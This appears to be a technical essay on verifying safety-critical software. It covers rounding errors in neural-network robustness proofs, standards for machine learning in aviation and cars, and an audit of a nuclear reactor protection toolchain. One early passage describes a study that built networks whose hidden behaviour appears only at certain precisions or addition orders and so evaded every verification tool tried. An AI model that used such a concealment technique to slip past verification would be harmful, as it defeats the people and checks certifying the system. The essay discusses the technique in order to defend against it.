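A neural network calculates in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and often replaces a negative result with zero. One common property to prove is robustness, which means that a small change to an input, such as slightly different pixels in an image, doesn't change how the network classifies it. Most verification tools prove this for an ideal network that calculates with real numbers.

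The deployed network usually calculates with floating-point numbers, often 32 bits long. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of operations therefore changes the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both results are 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this effect to hide behaviour from verification tools. They built a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They added it to a network that recognises handwritten digits and connected it to hidden neurons that change the answer at only one of the two precisions. One such network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic, but 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers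 tried eight verification tools in ten configurations, and none detected the hidden behaviour when it appeared only at a precision the tool didn't use.

The output of other networks in the study depended on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor and software library, one network was right 0.11 per cent of the time when it processed images one by one and 98.11 per cent of the time when it processed them in groups of ten. All the tools detected this network, but none detected another whose hidden behaviour depends on much rarer orders of addition. None of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered that behaviour.

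A tool that calculates exactly would not solve the problem, because it would still analyse the ideal network. According to Szász and colleagues, interval calculations give reliable bounds if they use the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed program. This requires the program to always add in the same order, which many parallel libraries don't guarantee.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

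The networks in that study were sabotaged. Murray asked whether rounding also defeats a verification tool on normally trained networks, and chose a tool that has a machine-checked proof and calculates in exact fractions.

The tool compares the network's score for its chosen class with each of the other scores. Suppose an image of a 3 scores 7 for "3" and 4 for "8", a gap of 3. The tool calculates a limit on how fast the gap can shrink as the image changes, say 5 per unit of change. If the image changes by up to 0.3 units, the gap shrinks by at most 1.5, so the network still answers "3" and the tool approves the image as robust.

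Rounding can invalidate this argument. If rounding can change the gap by up to 1 for any image, the true gap for the original image may be only 2. A permitted change to the image could reduce the true gap to 0.5, and rounding on the changed image could then lower the computed gap to −0.5, so the network would answer "8".

On three normally trained networks, Murray found no approved test image that failed in this way at the usual sizes of change. Failures appeared only on specially constructed images, with changes of about two millionths of a unit or less. Murray then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.06 apart, so the network loses fine detail before the subtraction. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent,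 and the tool still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted change that made the network give a different answer. Similar alterations to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 such images. The search could miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a robustness proof for a network that a team trains itself, for input changes of ordinary size. But a tool that ignores rounding can't distinguish such a network from a sabotaged one, which matters when the network comes from a supplier. Murray's method calculates how far rounding can move the outputs for every permitted input and requires a correspondingly larger gap. It rejected every image for which the search had found a failure, and checked each image in milliseconds. For most networks it approved nearly as many correctly classified images as before.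 It covers only simple layered networks with operations such as replacing negative values with zero, and not smooth functions such as the sigmoid, whose rounding needs further analysis.

### C code that follows the network layer by layer

An avionics project can fix the order of operations by generating plain C instead of using a parallel library. The code for one neuron could be:

`s = b;`

`for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s = s + w[i]*x[i];`

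`if (s < 0) s = 0;`

ACETONE, a research code generator from ONERA and its partners, produces C code from trained networks. A reviewer can trace each line to the network's definition, the additions always happen in the same order, and a team can analyze the code's worst-case execution time. If the team proves a bound for the C code with its actual rounding, CompCert's theorem extends that bound to the assembly code, provided the outputs are observable. A team using an ordinary compiler has to control whether the compiler merges multiplications and additions, because merging them changes the rounding.

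Traceable code doesn't solve the certification problem, because nearly all of the network's behaviour is in its weights. Training sets the weights together, so nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "recognise the runway". Code coverage is also very little help, because one test with a negative sum and one with a positive sum exercise every decision in the code above, however many weights the neuron has and even if all of them are wrong.

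### Standards for machine learning in aircraft and cars

EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards organisation for the vehicle and aerospace industries, formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap in aviation. Their standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. Its first edition covers supervised learning done offline, in which developers train a network on labelled examples before it enters service. In a mailing-list post, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) explained that the committee hopes regulators will accept the document as a means of compliance, as they accept DO-178C.

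EUROCAE opened the draft of ED-324 for public comment on 1 August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Committee slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a later target, 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish its analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in June 2027.

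Europe's aviation rules on AI are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments by September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present, and took comments until 12 August. An applicant who wants to put a neural network on an aircraft therefore currently has to agree much of the argument with the authority case by case.

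Car makers already have ISO/PAS 8800, a document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO keeps such documents for three years and can extend them once, for up to three more, before it must replace or withdraw them.

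## Auditing a whole toolchain: a nuclear reactor protection system

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement such as pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. Framatome builds these systems on a platform called TELEPERM XS. Engineers draw the protection functions as block diagrams, a code generator turns the diagrams into C, a separate program checks the C, and CompCert compiles it. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* describes version 4.5 of the main product line, TXS Core. Richard Kreckel, who introduced the checker, and Alexandre Bérard, who is improving the compiler, wrote the paper, so it describes their own work.

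Framatome counts 90 TELEPERM XS systems in 45 nuclear plants, but an assessor can't treat that record as evidence for the current tools. *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026) reports that the company added the checker in version 4.0 and CompCert in version 4.5. The US approval Framatome announced with the count is for TXS Compact, a different platform in the same family.

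*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2022), written by experts from nine countries, calls for evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff. It also calls for the plant's operator and its regulator to agree at the start of a project on what evidence will show that the system is safe. An audit of the toolchain supplies part of the evidence about the product.

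### From block diagrams to C

Engineers choose from more than 100 types of block and connect them with lines that carry signals. The generated C code consists almost entirely of calls to these blocks, which Framatome has compiled in advance, and assignments that move signals between them. Everything after the drawing stage runs automatically, and users are not allowed to intervene.

The checker reads the saved diagrams and the generated C, then compares four things:

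- **Blocks:** both versions contain the same blocks, with the same types and parameters.
- **Inputs and outputs:** both use the same hardware modules and network messages, carrying the same signals.
- **Connections:** every signal has the same source, destinations and type in both versions, and both invert the same true-or-false signals.
- **Calling order:** in each cycle, the C calls the source of a signal before its destination.

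CompCert runs only if all four comparisons succeed. Framatome wrote the checker in a different programming language from the generator, and the two share no source code.

It also works out the required order from the connections alone. Two older tools for nuclear software, RETRANS and the Russian GET-R1, rely on hints about the order that are stored with the diagram. Bérard and Kreckel point out that the code generator often writes these hints itself. An error in the generator could therefore put the same wrong order in both the hints and the C, and a checker that relied on the hints would accept it.

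### The ordering rule on a loop with a delay

Suppose a diagram adds up a signal over time. ADD adds the input to the output of DELAY. SWITCH passes on the sum, or 0 if an operator has disabled the loop. DELAY stores the result for the next cycle. Each block needs the output of another, so no calling order seems to satisfy the rule.

The checker solves this by splitting DELAY in two. READ supplies the value from the previous cycle, and STORE saves the new one. The connections now require READ before ADD, ADD before SWITCH, and SWITCH before STORE. If all values start at 0 and the input is always 2, SWITCH gives these outputs:

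| Calling order | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ, ADD, SWITCH, STORE | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| READ, SWITCH, ADD, STORE | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, SWITCH passes on the sum from the previous cycle, so the total rises half as fast. The checker rejects this code for calling SWITCH before ADD.

Blocks with no path between them may run in either order. Bérard and Kreckel call this a "strict weak ordering", but it is a strict partial order. An ALARM block unconnected to ADD and SWITCH could run before or after either one. In a strict weak ordering, ADD and SWITCH could then also run in either order, but here they can't. The mistake is harmless because the checker tests each connection separately.

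### Does the check prove that the C matches the diagram?

Bérard and Kreckel call the ordering condition "necessary and sufficient" for semantic preservation and write that a successful check proves semantic preservation. A short argument supports them, assuming that each block computes what the diagram specifies from its own inputs, parameters and stored values, and changes only its own outputs and stored values.

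Suppose the stored values match the diagram at the start of a cycle. The first block called then receives the right inputs and produces the right outputs. Every later block reads only signals that earlier calls have computed correctly, so its outputs are right too. The stored values therefore match the diagram again at the end of the cycle, and the same argument applies to the next one.

The argument does not cover a delay outside a loop. Suppose an alarm detects a fast rise in pressure by subtracting the previous reading from the current one. If the pressure goes from 70 to 75, the difference should be 5. But if the C code calls STORE before READ, the 75 overwrites the 70 and READ returns 75. The difference would always be 0, so the alarm would never sound, however fast the pressure rose.

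This order breaks none of the published rules. The pressure reading comes before STORE, and READ comes before the subtraction. In the loop, the chain of connections forced READ to come before STORE, but here no connection links them, and Bérard and Kreckel treat the two halves of a delay as unrelated within a cycle. The product may well have another safeguard, such as a block that keeps the old and new values in separate variables, and an assessor should ask what it is.

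The assumption about the blocks also needs evidence. The checker can confirm that the C calls a multiplication block, but not that the block multiplies correctly. Framatome qualifies each type of block separately. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that such general approval covers only the components, because a program can be correct for one set of data and wrong for another. An assessor should find out which compiler produced the blocks, since CompCert's theorem doesn't cover how CompCert-compiled code interacts with code from other compilers.

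Finally, the argument covers the rules but not the checker that applies them, and Bérard and Kreckel report no machine-checked proof of the checker. Wrong C would normally get through only if the generator made an error and the checker missed it, and separate development makes a shared programming mistake unlikely. But both tools read the same saved diagram. If the editor showed a line going to one input but saved it as going to another, both tools would work from the wrong connection. Both development teams could also misunderstand the same rule about diagrams, just as Kubavat's checker and translator misinterpreted C++ in the same way.

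An assessor could test how well the checker works in practice by planting faults. They could swap two calls, redirect a signal, remove an inversion, change a parameter or move STORE ahead of READ, then see whether the checker rejects each version.

### Faster copying with less to trust

CompCert produces inefficient code for copying small structures, which the generated C does often. Each signal is a small C structure, and the program copies signals from the input area to the blocks with lines such as `dstC1 = srcA1;`. A program can contain thousands of these lines in a row and runs them every cycle, typically every 50 milliseconds. According to Kreckel and Bérard, CompCert's code for these copies is about twice as large as GCC's and takes about twice as long to run.

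CompCert treats each structure copy as a single built-in operation that its optimisations cannot change. At the end of compilation, unproved OCaml code expands this operation into instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé list this expansion among the trusted parts that have produced wrong code, so making it more complex would have been risky.

Bérard instead worked on Chamois-CompCert, a version of CompCert that the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble maintains. The new version merges copies when both their sources and destinations are next to each other in memory. An unproved program proposes each merge and lists the original copies. A proved checker then runs the merged copy and the originals on symbols instead of numbers, and accepts the merge only if they have the same effect. Another new step works out how each copy is aligned in memory, because the processor can move more bytes at once from a suitably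 aligned address. Finally, a proved pass splits each copy into pieces that the processor can each move in one step.

For example, suppose a four-byte structure starts at an address divisible by four, and a five-byte structure follows it. If the compiler assumes only that the second structure starts at an even address, it copies the first in one step and the second in three steps of two, two and one bytes. After merging them, it can copy all nine bytes in three steps instead of four, as four, four and one.

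The developers tested the change with a real reactor protection system on TXS hardware. On 82 processors, the functions that copy inputs ran 1.64 times as fast on average. The developers then changed the code generator to sort the signals so that those adjacent in the source were more often adjacent in the destination. This gave a further speedup of 1.16 times, for a total of 1.90, and made the code as fast as GCC's. The total speedup applies only to the input-copying functions. If they took 20 per cent of a cycle, the whole cycle would become about 9 per cent shorter.

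Sorting the signals also shows an advantage of checking each output. Framatome would have to manage the change to its generator, but the evidence for the C code would still come from the checker, which would examine the new code the same way it examined the old.

The trusted base is smaller but not gone, because the compiler still translates each small piece into instructions without proof, using one fixed rule for each case. The developers couldn't replace the pieces with ordinary loads and stores, because CompCert's definition of memory has no way to treat part of a pointer as an ordinary byte. They also had to change that definition to support the alignment step. An assessor has to read the changes because all of CompCert's languages share the definition.

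Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* (2026) lists the new expansion pass next to its proof, and anyone with the source can run Rocq on both. But Framatome has not yet put the improved compiler into TXS Core, and Bérard and Kreckel say that practical and administrative work remains. AbsInt's qualification evidence for its own version of CompCert, including that for the ATR computer, would not automatically apply to Chamois-CompCert.

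### From assembly code to a running machine

CompCert's proof stops at assembly code. Bérard and Kreckel write that any of several linkers can then produce the TXS executable, but they describe no separate check on the assembler or linker. MTU used Valex for that check on its diesel controller. In 2018 Valex supported only PowerPC processors. TXS Core uses ARMv7, so Framatome would need an ARM version.

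Valex has no machine-checked proof either, as *CompCertELF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out. According to Kästner and colleagues, Valex also uses the same program to read executables as AbsInt's timing and stack analysers. If that program misread an instruction, all three tools could give wrong results, so an assessor shouldn't count them as fully independent.

Wang and colleagues extended CompCert's proof to object files in ELF, a standard format. Their proved assembler encodes each instruction as bytes. Linking was harder because CompCert's theorem treats a program as named functions and variables in any order, whereas a real linker joins whole blocks of code and data, and their order determines the addresses. The researchers therefore proved that reordering the definitions doesn't change what the program does.

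The extension took about 23,000 lines of Coq and a little over one person-year, so closing this gap takes far less work than building a verified compiler. But it works only for 32-bit x86 processors, and its object files are larger because it always uses the most general form of an instruction. Programs that need library files still go through the ordinary GNU linker. Framatome could not use it for TXS Core without new work to support ARM.

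Time and stack limits need evidence from the compiled program. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) suggests calculating the stack limit from the chains of function calls, which is simple if the program has no recursion or function pointers. IEC 60880 rules out recursion for the most critical functions. Suppose the main function needs 80 bytes of stack, the diagram function it calls needs 240, and the largest block needs 96. The program needs at most 416 bytes, plus any space for interrupts.

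An assessor needs an upper limit on run time that fits within the 50-millisecond cycle. The run times from the 82 processors are measurements, and the test may have missed a slower case. MTU calculated its limit by static analysis of the executable.

The processor must also execute each instruction as CompCert's definition of ARM assembly specifies. Framatome tests whether each type of hardware works correctly and withstands heat and other environmental conditions, electromagnetic interference, mechanical loads and earthquakes. These tests can reveal a badly designed or fragile board, but they can't cover every sequence of instructions.

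### A silent alarm in a correct chain

Even if every link works perfectly, the system can still fail because of an arithmetic error in the diagram itself. For example, a diagram might contain the tank alarm from Dantas and colleagues, which stays silent when the tank is 88 per cent full because multiplying the sensor reading by 100 overflows 16-bit arithmetic.

A checker like Framatome's would report no errors in any block, connection or call. A verified compiler would preserve the wrong result, and a correct linker and processor would reproduce it. A 32-bit processor such as the ones in TXS Core would help only if the multiplication block also stored its result in more than 16 bits.

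Engineers can find the fault by proving the requirement with the block's actual number size and the sensor's actual range. Dantas and colleagues do this with ESBMC-Arduino, which works out the range automatically. It uses each input's address to tell whether the input is analogue, and takes the sensor's resolution from a short description of the board. Two other analysers, CBMC and Frama-C, found the same overflow, but their users had to enter the range by hand.

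The proof depends on that description. A 10-bit sensor gives readings up to 1,023, which can be multiplied by at most 32 without risking overflow in 16-bit arithmetic. If a technician fits a 14-bit sensor, readings can reach 16,383, and even multiplying by 3 can overflow. The old proof would no longer apply, although nobody had changed the diagram or the code. Dantas and colleagues did not run their programs on physical boards, so they have not tested their descriptions against real hardware.

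### The audit, link by link

The regulators consider tests of the finished system essential, and Bérard and Kreckel don't expect their toolchain to replace any of them. They expect it to help more when a plant later changes a few functions, for example during a maintenance shutdown. The toolchain also gives engineers a reason to trust the simulations and model checking they usually carry out on the diagrams.

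The table shows the audit of TXS Core 4.5, without the Chamois-CompCert improvements. Where Bérard and Kreckel describe no evidence for a link, the table lists a method that could supply some.

| Link | Evidence | Who can recheck it | What is still trusted | Sign that the link has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to diagram | Reviews, simulation and model checking of the diagram, and tests of the finished system | The plant's engineers and the regulator | The requirements, and the number sizes and input ranges that each proof assumes | A test misses an expected shutdown, or a sensor reading leaves its assumed range |
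| Diagram to C | The independent checker's comparison of blocks, inputs and outputs, connections and calling order | Framatome, and assessors with access to the checker and saved diagrams | The checker, the diagram editor and the handling of delays outside loops | The checker rejects the C, or the diagram and the C give different outputs for the same inputs |
| Function blocks | Separate qualification of each type | Framatome, and assessors with access to the blocks and their test results | Behaviour on untested inputs, and the compiler that produced the blocks | A block gives a wrong output or changes another block's data |
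| C to assembly code | CompCert's theorem, if an analysis has ruled out undefined behaviour in the C | Anyone with CompCert's source can rerun the proof; the analysis also needs the generated C | Mainly the front end, the definitions of C and ARM assembly, the expansion of memory copies and the printing of instructions | The same C gives different outputs with another compiler |
| Assembly code to executable | No separate check described; a tool like Valex for ARM could supply one | Anyone with the compiler's output, the executable and a disassembler | The assembler, linker and libraries | Instructions, addresses or initial data in the executable don't match the compiler's output |
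| Time and stack limits | Measured times for input copying; static analysis of the executable could supply upper limits | Anyone with the executable, the analyser and the hardware details | The analyser's model of the processor, and any limits on loops that engineers supply | A cycle overruns, or the stack grows past its reserved space |
| Executable to hardware | Tests of each hardware type | Test laboratories with the same hardware | The processor's design and the quality of each manufactured unit | A self-test fails, or identical processors disagree on the same inputs; a software fault would affect them all alike |
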